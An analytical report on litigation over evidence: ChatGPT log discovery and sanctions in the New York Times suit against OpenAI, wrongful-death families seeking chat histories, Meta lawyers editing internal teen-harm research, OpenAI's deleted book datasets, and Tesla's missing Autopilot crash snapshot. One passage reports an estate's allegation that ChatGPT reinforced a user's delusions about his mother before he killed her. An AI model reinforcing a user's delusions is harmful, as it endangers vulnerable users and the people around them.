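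OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample. It offered to search the 20 million chats for text from Times articles and produce only the matches, along with general data on how people had used ChatGPT. This would have exposed far fewer people's chats, but OpenAI, the defendant, would have run the search that determined which evidence the plaintiffs saw. A search for matching text could miss close paraphrases, and the plaintiffs could not have checked the chats it left out.

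Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November 2025 to produce all 20 million logs. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and the news organisations told her that its privacy concern was "simply a pretext" (News Plaintiffs, 2025). The two sides also argued over a copyright suit against Anthropic, which had offered five million prompts and answers in that case without filtering them for relevance. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter to the court that the judge in that suit had never had to decide whether to order Anthropic to produce them.

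On 2 December Wang refused to reconsider. She found that OpenAI had not shown how producing the chats would put users' privacy at risk, since names had been removed and a protective order limited who could see them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). She also asked why OpenAI had spent time and money removing personal details from the entire sample if it never meant to produce it. She wrote that OpenAI had either changed its mind or done the work as a tactic or for some other undisclosed reason, and she thought none of these reflected well on the company.

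OpenAI took the matter to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case. It argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that Wang had called users' privacy concerns "sincere" and then minimised them, and that disclosure on this scale could not be proportionate. Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a wiretap case, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls the government had recorded, because the users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

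Relevance outweighed privacy partly because the plaintiffs were suing over ChatGPT's outputs, so the logs were direct evidence of the alleged infringement. The safeguards had also reduced the privacy risk, but they had not eliminated it. A conversation about a rare disease in a small town could identify someone even without a name. OpenAI was right about that risk, but its own search proposal would have required the plaintiffs to trust OpenAI to answer the central factual question in the case.

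OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, before Stein had ruled on its objection. An AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it. At a hearing in January, Wang calculated that this was more than a thousand redactions for each of about 15.4 million logs. She called the redactions "mind boggling" and the data "unusable". OpenAI had described the redactions as "intentionally robust". It produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, about a week before the end of fact discovery, the period for collecting evidence.

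### OpenAI's witness

Later that month the plaintiffs questioned Vincent Monaco, whom OpenAI had designated to testify for it about regurgitation. They asked him about Project Giraffe, the company's internal work on regurgitation, and afterwards asked Wang to order the release of conversation datasets connected with the project.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs could show what ChatGPT did before OpenAI reduced or fixed the problem. The order also called for a procedure to remove identifying details from them, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

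Wang (2026) also formally found, in *Opinion and Order*, that Monaco "was not sufficiently prepared" to testify and that his answers, together with a pattern of objections by OpenAI's side, had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. She ordered OpenAI to make him available again. According to a news report that Currier reposted on a copyright blog, she put off deciding on sanctions until she saw how he did the second time, and she might impose fines or recommend treating some of his answers as admissions.

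This is the firmest finding against OpenAI in the dispute, but it covers only how the company prepared its witness and behaved while lawyers questioned him. Wang did not find in that order that OpenAI had illegally destroyed logs.

### The July 2026 sanctions motion

Monaco testified again on 8 April, and on 9 July the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed a motion for sanctions. They accuse OpenAI of deleting logs it had a duty to keep, and of hiding for two years that it could search its training data and logs for their articles. They seek no sanctions against Microsoft (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI*, 2026).

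The plaintiffs allege that after the Times sued, OpenAI destroyed virtually all its API logs and billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or had chosen not to save. They also complain that on at least 24 occasions OpenAI compressed logs, tens of billions in total, which made them unsearchable. This second complaint is much weaker, because compression did not necessarily destroy the evidence. OpenAI planned the 20 million sample on the basis that it could retrieve and decompress stored conversations, although doing so was slow and expensive.

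More seriously, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after Wang's order of May 2025. They say that over a million of the conversations chosen for the sample, about 5%, disappeared before OpenAI delivered it, and that OpenAI replaced them with others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The plaintiffs describe the two groups together as 10% of the sample and more than two million logs. They appear to have rounded up, since 731,402 is less than 4% of the 20 million logs in the sample.

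They also argue that the replacements skewed the sample. Their expert's analysis, much of which is redacted in the public version, concerns chats in which ChatGPT fetched news articles from the web. If OpenAI's replacements included fewer of these chats, the sample would understate how often ChatGPT used the plaintiffs' journalism in this way. The 88 million older logs can't make up for any shortfall because they contain no such chats.

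Whether these deletions broke the May order depends partly on when they happened. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it did not deliver the sample until December. A chat it deleted in August should have been in the separate store. A chat a user deleted in October was no longer covered by that duty, but OpenAI still had a general duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit, and it knew which chats it had agreed to sample.

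The plaintiffs say Monaco testified that OpenAI considered how to comply with the May order, decided it would be hard and did nothing. Most of that testimony is redacted in the public version of the motion. Their account conflicts with OpenAI's statement to the court in May 2025 that it was taking what steps it could, and with its public statements that it had moved the data to a separate system. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang said she had an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied, but she had not decided the question.

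### The search tools

The plaintiffs base their accusation of concealment on a comparison of what OpenAI told the court with what Monaco later said. In September 2024 OpenAI's lawyer said the company did not "currently have tools to search" its training datasets efficiently. In May 2025 Monaco said in a sworn statement that OpenAI's infrastructure had no mechanism for searching a large dataset of output logs for specific content, and that the company would have to design one.

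The plaintiffs say OpenAI began work on regurgitation in May 2022, before ChatGPT launched. By June 2023, they say, it had assembled 78 million ChatGPT conversations and removed personal details from them, and it had tools to test such conversations for copied text. They also say that shortly after the Times sued, OpenAI searched its API logs for the examples of regurgitation attached to the newspaper's complaint.

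If this account is right, OpenAI already had a scrubbed dataset almost four times the size of the sample that the two sides spent more than eight months negotiating. The plaintiffs also say OpenAI could have searched each month's logs for their articles before deleting the logs, as they proposed early in 2025. OpenAI opposed this, saying it lacked the technology.

OpenAI's earlier statements could still be partly accurate. Seventy-eight million conversations are less than 1% of tens of billions, and a tool that works on a prepared dataset may not work on a compressed archive. OpenAI told the court in 2026 that Project Giraffe was meant to answer a different question from the plaintiffs', and that its datasets came from the same pool as the 20 million sample. Monaco had also worded one of his statements carefully, calling 20 million records far more than he had previously scrubbed "using this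 API", which does not rule out a larger dataset scrubbed in another way.

But a literally accurate answer can still mislead the plaintiffs and the court if it leaves out a large searchable dataset while they are working out how to search the logs. The sworn statement of May 2025 is harder to defend because it referred to "a large dataset" and not only to the full archive.

In May 2026 OpenAI told the plaintiffs that the 78 million conversations had been available for them to inspect in the training data since April 2025. The plaintiffs reply that OpenAI had spent months resisting production of those conversations, partly on privacy grounds. Either OpenAI did not know what it had made available or it knew and didn't say, and both would reflect poorly on how it was managing the evidence.

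### The penalties sought and OpenAI's answer

The plaintiffs' most important request is for the court to find that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation and use of their articles. They want the court to tell the jury this and forbid OpenAI from arguing otherwise. They also ask the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million logs for any purpose, while letting the plaintiffs use it to illustrate how ChatGPT works, and to award them their legal costs.

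That finding would establish by court order much of what the plaintiffs had hoped to prove from the logs. They argue first under Rule 37(b), which covers disobedience of court orders. Under that rule, they say, even negligence can be enough. They also rely on Rule 37(e), which reserves the harshest penalties for parties that lost electronic evidence with intent to deprive an opponent of it. Without the May 2025 order, the plaintiffs would have to prove much more about OpenAI's motives to get the same result.

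OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the accusations "blatantly false" and said the Times was still trying to invade the privacy of people with no connection to the case (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*).

In August, OpenAI responded in court to the sanctions motion, accusing the plaintiffs of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It pointed to the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent producing evidence. It also argued that the plaintiffs had built the motion on routine practices in a heavily litigated case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The complaint about an end run has some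 force, because a judge could cure a flawed sample with a milder remedy than declaring the underlying facts proved. But the amount OpenAI spent does not show whether it kept the logs it was told to keep.

OpenAI and the plaintiffs accuse each other of deleting evidence. The plaintiffs say that in November 2024 OpenAI's engineers erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from a machine OpenAI had provided for inspecting training data. OpenAI replies in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times had asked for the change that caused the loss and could have run its searches again. It also accuses the Times of deleting records of its own use of OpenAI's models.

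After receiving the motion, Wang told the two sides to propose a schedule for further briefs by 17 July, according to *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). The motion still appears undecided, as OpenAI's chronology of the case, which runs to 30 October 2026, lists no ruling on it. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the parties were waiting for a decision on summary judgment, in which a judge can resolve claims without a trial.

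### A dead user's conversations

Families who sue OpenAI over a death need different evidence than the newspapers do. They want every conversation that one person had, in order and with dates, so a random sample with the names removed is no use to them.

OpenAI has custody of these logs, but a relative who can unlock a dead user's phone or account can read and copy any chats still saved there. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, found his conversations with ChatGPT this way and quoted them in the wrongful-death suit they brought against OpenAI that August. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that they had quoted selectively, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal, which kept them from the public.

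The estate of Suzanne Adams did not have that kind of access. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Soelberg had posted videos of some of his ChatGPT conversations online, but the estate said in its complaint that OpenAI had declined to provide the full chat history. It argued that users own their chats under OpenAI's terms, so Soelberg's had passed to his own estate, and it said that his estate had also asked for them without success. In its public statement, OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filings, but did not address the logs.

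In Raine, OpenAI argued that context was needed, which is a good argument for reading whole conversations. The same argument seems to favour disclosure to Adams's estate, at least under a protective order. The videos Soelberg posted are a poor substitute for the complete record because he may have left out the conversations closest to the killing.

Owning the words in a chat does not automatically give an estate the right to a copy from the company that stores them. The US Stored Communications Act restricts when some online services may disclose the contents of users' messages. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the representatives of a dead man's estate could consent to the disclosure of his emails. With that consent, the Act allowed Yahoo to hand over the emails but did not require it to. It is unclear how far the Act, which was written for messages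 between people, covers conversations with a chatbot. Families can also seek the records by suing OpenAI, because a judge can order a party to a lawsuit to produce relevant records.

The privacy objection is weaker here than in the copyright case, where most of the 20 million conversations came from people with no part in the dispute. A dead user's chats may be the main evidence of what happened to them. But those chats can also include details about living friends and relatives, and things the user would never have wanted their family to read. A judge can deal with most of this by limiting who sees the transcripts, as OpenAI proposed for the newspapers' lawyers.

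Families can also destroy the evidence by accident. Closing a ChatGPT account schedules its saved conversations for permanent deletion within 30 days, so a relative who closes a dead person's online accounts could erase the chats before speaking to a lawyer. If the person died in the summer of 2025, chats they had deleted may survive in the data OpenAI set aside for the newspapers' lawsuit. OpenAI says it can use that data only to meet legal obligations, which would presumably include a judge's order in a wrongful-death suit.

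## Lawyers' control over internal research at Meta and OpenAI

A legal hold can preserve only records that exist. ChatGPT logs accumulate automatically, but a research finding exists only if staff run the study and write down the result, and company lawyers may influence both steps. The most detailed public evidence of how lawyers use this influence comes from lawsuits against Meta. These cases concern research on social media and virtual reality, not language models, but the same rules on legal privilege apply to an AI developer that studies how its chatbot affects people.

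### The virtual reality research

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta had suppressed research on children who used its virtual reality headsets. They and other current and former employees had given Congress internal documents. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. He said a superior then told the researchers to delete the recording and their notes. The whistleblowers also said Meta's lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed studies of young users.

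Meta replied that the whistleblowers had used a few examples to construct a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It also said that privacy rules required it to delete data about children under 13 collected without a parent's consent. That is a good reason to delete a recording, but Meta could have kept an anonymous note that adults were approaching young children. It is also hard to tell from the number of approved studies what the lawyers did to them. The whistleblowers' claims remain allegations, because a Senate hearing does not end in a verdict.

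### Four documents in the District of Columbia

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had misled consumers about its platforms. Meta handed over documents and later demanded four of them back (a "clawback"), saying they contained privileged legal advice.

The four documents are messages sent between Meta's researchers from November 2022 to July 2023 about what lawyers had told them. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia describes them in the *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove findings about teenagers' developmental vulnerability because government investigators could use them. The third is about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth is about a presentation to executives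 on the harmful content that teenagers saw.

A company that claims privilege has to prove that the communication was confidential and made to get legal advice. Williams assumed for the sake of argument that the four documents met this test, then considered two ways Meta might have lost the protection.

A client can waive privilege, usually by disclosing the advice to someone else. The District argued that Meta had done this when an executive denied in an interview that the company hid unwelcome research, and again when its researchers testified about lawyers' involvement in their work. Williams ruled that neither the interview nor the testimony waived privilege, because neither revealed what the lawyers had advised.

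The District won on the crime-fraud exception, which removes protection from advice that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. In the District of Columbia, the exception also covers misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". Williams noted that Meta's lawyers had advised the researchers while the company already faced related lawsuits. On 23 October 2025 she found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed the advice to obscure its liability. She added in a footnote that she had not decided whether Meta had done so.

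Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026, but within days two California courts had examined the same four documents and declined to apply the exception.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce* (2026), which supported Meta, quotes both California rulings. The federal court had the employees' sworn statements, which Williams had declined to consider, and found that the versions from before and after the legal advice still existed. The state court in Los Angeles held that advice on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it is privileged as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

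The Chamber argued that Williams's reasoning would expose much ordinary legal advice. For example, lawyers routinely tell staff not to present one person's guess as the company's conclusion, which could make a later claim harder to prove. This is a fair objection to a test as vague as "obfuscation", but a less convincing defence of removing a measurement that nobody has called inaccurate.

The California approach also has a gap, because it depends on whether evidence was destroyed or concealed. If a lawyer persuades a team not to run a study, there are no results to destroy, so the lawyer's advice would stay privileged under the Los Angeles court's wording.

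In July 2026 the District of Columbia's highest court refused to overturn Williams's orders. It held only that Meta had not shown a "clear and indisputable" right to relief, as Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row* reported. That standard is hard to meet, so the decision is only a weak endorsement of her reasoning.

The exception is also limited in time. In a copyright suit over the data Meta used to train its AI models, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused to apply the exception to one document. The plaintiffs had cited no authority for extending it to documents written after the alleged crime was complete. A lawyer's note on how to describe a past deletion might therefore stay secret, even though advice to carry out the deletion would not.

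### The presentation for Instagram's head

A fuller account of one of these episodes came out in August 2026, when 29 states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California. The states accused Meta of illegally collecting children's data, and four also accused it of designing addictive products and misleading the public about the risks. On 25 August the states showed the jury a staff chat from 7 July 2023 about a presentation for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Max Eulenstein, its head of product.

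According to the slides, teenagers on Instagram saw content about bullying, suicide, hate and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult rate. In the chat, which MLex (2026) quotes, the staff complained that lawyers were taking out some of their strongest slides. The lawyers also changed a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media to say that they "care deeply" about it.

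One employee, Meagan Palatino, copied an in-house lawyer's instruction into the chat. The lawyer wanted the deck "buttoned up" so that it created "no litigation exposure risk for Max or Adam". Palatino guessed that the lawyers did not want a record of what leaders who might have to testify had seen, and the instruction is hard to read in any other way.

Mosseri testified that this was "all news to me" and that he had never encouraged staff to bring him less information. He said lawyers reviewed documents to check that they were accurate and that Instagram was complying with the law. Francesco Fogu, the design director whose team prepared the slides, said he was surprised because nobody had told him to hide data from leadership before. But Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* reports that Fogu was eventually allowed to tell the executives the figures aloud, and that the figures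 remained in reports linked from the presentation. Fogu also said under questioning by Meta's lawyer that the 1.5 figure appeared on a different slide, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

If Fogu is right, Meta's leaders could still have learned everything in the original slides, and the research survived. The edits mainly affected the evidence of what Mosseri knew. A slide would have shown that someone presented the figure to him. A spoken remark leaves only people's memories, and a link does not prove that he opened it. A legal hold would not have helped much, because it does not require a company to write down its findings.

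The states obtained the full chat only during that day's proceedings. A magistrate judge had earlier ruled that parts of it were privileged, but the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, overruled those decisions. She found that Meta had redacted business advice, which privilege does not cover even if a lawyer gives it. The chat appears to be the fourth document from the District of Columbia case, since the date and subject match. Williams had needed to find probable cause of misconduct to release it, but Gonzalez Rogers released the redacted parts without that finding because in her view they had never been privileged.

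Meta settled before the jury reached a verdict. On 26 August, the day after the testimony, the states announced that Meta would pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The jury's verdict would have been only advisory, and Gonzalez Rogers would have decided whether Meta was liable.

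Meta had lost other cases that year. In March, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million. In August, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards teenagers' mental health. MLex says the 2023 chat had not been used in the earlier trials.

### The privilege claims Meta withdrew

The argument about privilege continued after the settlement because thousands of families and school districts are also suing Meta before Gonzalez Rogers. During the states' trial she had called the company's in-house lawyer "absolutely wrong" about the standard for privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Atty 'Absolutely Wrong' On Client Privilege, Judge Warns*. In September she ordered Meta to look again at 300 documents. The plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited as an example Instagram-branded hats embroidered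 with "a/c priv", the abbreviation lawyers use when they list withheld documents (Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*).

The review also produced more serious evidence than the hats, which were presumably a joke. In October Meta agreed to a much larger review, supervised by Suzanne Segal, a retired magistrate judge. The review must cover an average of at least 20,000 documents a week and finish by 30 December 2026. According to a plaintiffs' motion described in *Meta Accused of Hiding Evidence in Teen Addiction Lawsuits, Faces Sanctions* (Lozano, 2026), by mid-November Meta had reversed its decision to withhold or redact about 93% of the documents examined.

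The 93% is the plaintiffs' figure, and the rate may differ for the remaining documents. A company might also give up a valid claim over a harmless document to avoid arguing about it. Even so, the rate is remarkable. Meta released tens of thousands of records more than 18 months after the original deadlines and about three months before the next trial. By then, the plaintiffs had missed the chance to ask witnesses about them in depositions.

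The plaintiffs want Gonzalez Rogers to tell jurors about the withholding and to make Meta pay their legal fees for the dispute. Meta says its lawyers claimed privilege in good faith and that the plaintiffs are trying to turn a routine disagreement into an advantage at trial. She is due to hear the motion on 14 December.

### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

OpenAI faces a similar dispute over why it deleted Books1 and Books2, two collections of books it had used to train early models, including GPT-3. The collections contained books from Library Genesis, an online library of pirated copies. OpenAI deleted both in mid-2022, a few months before it launched ChatGPT and about a year before authors began to sue it for copyright infringement. Their claims were later joined with the New York Times' suit before Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who issued the ChatGPT log orders.

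OpenAI first said it had deleted the datasets because it no longer used them. When the authors asked for evidence about this, it tried to withdraw "non-use" as a reason and argued that all its reasons for the deletion were privileged. OpenAI denies that it changed its account and blames imprecise wording for the confusion.

On 24 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its communications with in-house lawyers about the deletion. She held that a company can't give the court a reason and then call the same reason privileged when its opponent wants to check it. She also found that OpenAI had put its state of mind in dispute by denying that it had infringed copyright wilfully. Many of the staff messages she reviewed from a Slack channel about removing the Library Genesis data contained no request for legal advice, and adding a lawyer to the channel did not make everything in it privileged.

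Meta avoided waiver in the District of Columbia because its executive had spoken to the press only in general terms and revealed no legal advice, but OpenAI had given its explanation in the lawsuit itself, where the authors were entitled to test it. OpenAI's reason also matters for damages, since a US court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, five times the ordinary maximum.

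OpenAI disagreed with the order and said it would appeal. A district judge can set aside this kind of ruling by a magistrate judge only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law.

If OpenAI deleted the books in 2022 because it had stopped using them, it probably had no duty to keep them. But if it deleted them because it expected authors to sue, it may already have had that duty, and the deletion could count as spoliation. Taking legal advice about copyright does not prove that OpenAI expected a lawsuit, because companies often take such advice when they don't expect one. The messages could show why OpenAI deleted the books, so both sides care a great deal about them.

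### Whether liability discourages research

These disputes suggest that cautious lawyers might well advise AI developers against studying whether their products harm users. If a study found that a company's chatbot makes depressed users worse, for example, the report could become the plaintiffs' best exhibit, because it would prove that the company knew. Without the study, the plaintiffs would have to prove both the harm and the company's knowledge of it by other means.

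Some evidence suggests that Meta preferred not to know certain things about its young users. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that the company took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13 (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). Not knowing a user's age has a direct legal benefit, because the federal children's privacy law covers a general-audience service only when the company has actual knowledge that a user is under 13. Documents unsealed in autumn 2026 also indicate that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*.

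Meta was worried about bad publicity as well as lawsuits. One employee in the July 2023 chat thought the edits were meant "to avoid more facebook files", a reference to the internal research that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. Mosseri testified that after that leak, Instagram moved sensitive research on teenagers into a single team and let fewer people see it. A senior Meta analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not publish its user research because people would misinterpret it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). Fear of bad publicity alone would give a company much the same reasons to be cautious, so protecting research from use in court would remove only part of the incentive.

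It is also very hard to measure how much research never happens because of liability, since nobody can count the studies that people decided not to propose. The Meta documents show lawyers changing and obstructing particular pieces of work, but they don't show how much more Meta would have studied if it could not be sued.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a study would help a developer fix a fault and that the fix is worth $5 million to it. If there is a 10% chance that the report ends up before a jury and adds $100 million to an award, its expected legal cost is $10 million. A developer that cared only about money would not commission the study.

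One answer is to penalise developers for failing to investigate. If the jury would have added $60 million for that failure anyway, the report adds only another $40 million. Its expected cost falls to $4 million, and the study is worth doing. American law already does this to some extent. A manufacturer can be liable for dangers it should have known about, and courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids confirming a probable fact as if they knew it. In its 2026 guidance, the Justice Department also asks prosecutors to consider whether a company can reconstruct what its AI did.

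But it is difficult to prove what a developer should have known when it holds nearly all the data. Outside scientists can study a drug or a chemical themselves, but they can't easily discover that a chatbot gives worse advice late in long conversations if only the developer has enough of those conversations to notice. Penalties for ignorance would probably work best with a specific duty to test for named harms, because a court could then see that a required test was missing.

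Another answer is to protect some safety reviews from use in court. US law does this for hospitals. They can send analyses of medical errors to a patient safety organisation in confidence, while the patient's medical records remain available as evidence. The law could similarly protect an AI developer's staff discussions of what went wrong, while leaving the transcripts and test results open to discovery. Engineers could then speculate about causes without worrying that a lawyer would read their guesses to a jury.

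The Meta review suggests how companies might misuse such a rule. If a company can wrongly withhold tens of thousands of documents under a privilege that courts have defined for centuries, it could easily apply a new one too broadly. Someone outside the company would have to check which documents it labels as protected, as Segal is doing now, but preferably earlier than three months before a trial. The protection would also have to exclude measurements, such as the figures on what teenagers saw on Instagram, so that companies could not use it to hide facts about their products.

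Companies also have their own reasons to do the research. Fogu said the 2023 presentation was the catalyst for Teen Accounts, a set of protections that Instagram launched in 2024. Research can help in court too. Meta's lawyer used a 2023 email from the well-being team to show the jury that the company cared about teenagers' safety.

A developer will study a bug that annoys paying customers whether or not anyone might sue, but it has much less reason to study a harm if the remedy would reduce use of the product. One Meta document shown to the jury said that the company had kept its teen-safety tools optional and limited how often it promoted them "to minimize ecosystem impact". One of these tools reminded teenagers to take a break, and at one point before Instagram turned it on by default, only 1.8% of them used it. Meta had measured this, but Mosseri confirmed in court that the company had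 never disclosed the figure.

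## Crash data held by Tesla and by air accident investigators

Modern cars record crashes automatically, whereas Meta's staff could choose whether to write a finding down. Teslas send these records to the company. When an airliner crashes in the United States, a public agency takes the recorders, and the airline must keep its other records until the agency releases them. A lawsuit over a death in Florida shows what can happen when the maker of an automated system holds the evidence, and the rules for air accidents suggest some remedies.

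### What the car sent to Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car crossed an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The SUV struck the couple standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

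After the impact, the car's computer gathered camera video, sensor readings and Autopilot data into one file, which Tesla calls a snapshot. It sent the file to Tesla, received confirmation, and marked its own copy for deletion. This took about three minutes, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), a hostile but detailed account that draws on the trial transcripts. From a snapshot, Tesla can make an "augmented video" showing what the car detected and its planned path.

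Marking the local copy for deletion was standard practice, but it left Tesla with the only copy that anyone could easily read.

### Five years without the snapshot

Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol investigated the death. He testified that in May 2019 he asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena, and that the lawyer told him to write a letter instead and dictated what to request. Electrek reports that Riso received call logs and the owner's manual, but no snapshot.

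That June, Riso took the car's two main computers to a Tesla service centre. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told Riso it was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Switching the computer on was risky because automatic updates could have overwritten the data marked for deletion.

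According to Judge Beth Bloom's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), in May 2023 the plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data and an augmented video. Tesla handed over front-camera footage and some logs, but said it could not find a snapshot. In May 2024 it told the court that it had no more log data to produce.

The plaintiffs were preparing to go to trial without the snapshot when, in August 2024, they obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them. They enlisted a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. He says Tesla suggested switching the computer on to see what it held, which he thought would probably destroy evidence. He worked from a forensic copy of its memory instead. In October, within minutes, he found key data marked for deletion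 and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

### Tesla's account of the missing data

Tesla then admitted that it had held the snapshot since the crash, and blamed its index for its failure to find it. When a snapshot arrives, Tesla's system normally lists it under an ID for the car's Autopilot computer. The system then splits it into files and stores them under an ID for the trip. Tesla said it had searched for both IDs, found neither and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

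Joel Smith, Tesla's lawyer, said the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. He told the jury that Tesla would never have thought of hiding the data, because it showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

A faulty index could explain why an honest search found nothing, but Tesla's account does not explain why the entries were missing. Testimony from the Autopilot team suggested that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had deleted the copy deliberately and steered Riso away from the snapshot. They asked Bloom to enter a default judgment or declare Autopilot defective without a trial on that point.

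On 14 April 2025 Bloom refused both requests. She was "not persuaded that Tesla willfully withheld information or deliberately attempted to destroy evidence", though she found it negligent. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the snapshot, including lawyers' and experts' fees. Her finding on intent deserves more weight than Electrek's headline, since she had reviewed the depositions and both sides' arguments. But because she set a very high standard for proving bad faith, her finding doesn't rule it out.

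The penalty was mild partly because the plaintiffs had obtained the data themselves three months before trial. Bloom found that they had lost time and money because of the delay, but that it had not damaged their case. If the Highway Patrol had thrown the computers away, the plaintiffs would probably never have learned that the snapshot existed, and Tesla would have paid nothing for failing to find it.

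In a separate Florida case, a judge did find that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of orders to produce evidence. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that Tesla handed over 123,000 pages of test records and related material in July 2025, four days before a sanctions hearing and 22 months after the first order. Those records were unrelated to the Key Largo snapshot, so they prove little about Tesla's motives there, but the delay shows that a court order alone may not get records out of a company quickly.

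### The verdict and the appeal

The jury in Benavides saw an augmented video that greentheonly had made from the recovered data. In it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, the car would reach the vehicle in less than two seconds and the pedestrian in about 1.3 seconds.

Both sides used the car's records to support their case. The plaintiffs' expert said the car's map marked the area as a restricted zone for automatic steering, but Autopilot neither disengaged nor warned about it. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) said the car had given McGee one audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds before the crash. It also said McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which stopped the cruise control from braking.

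In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

Tesla argued that the dispute over the data had prejudiced the jury. Three witnesses had testified only about that dispute. After they testified, Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of data after the crash had no bearing on punitive damages, because it could not have caused the plaintiffs' injuries. But she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about Autopilot's defects. Tesla's motion quotes one of the plaintiffs' experts, who told the press she thought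 the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

Tesla's complaint is reasonable, since a jury that believes a company hid evidence may punish it for that instead of for the crash. Nobody can tell how much of the award came from that belief, but losing track of a record may have cost Tesla far more through the jury's award than through Bloom's sanctions order.

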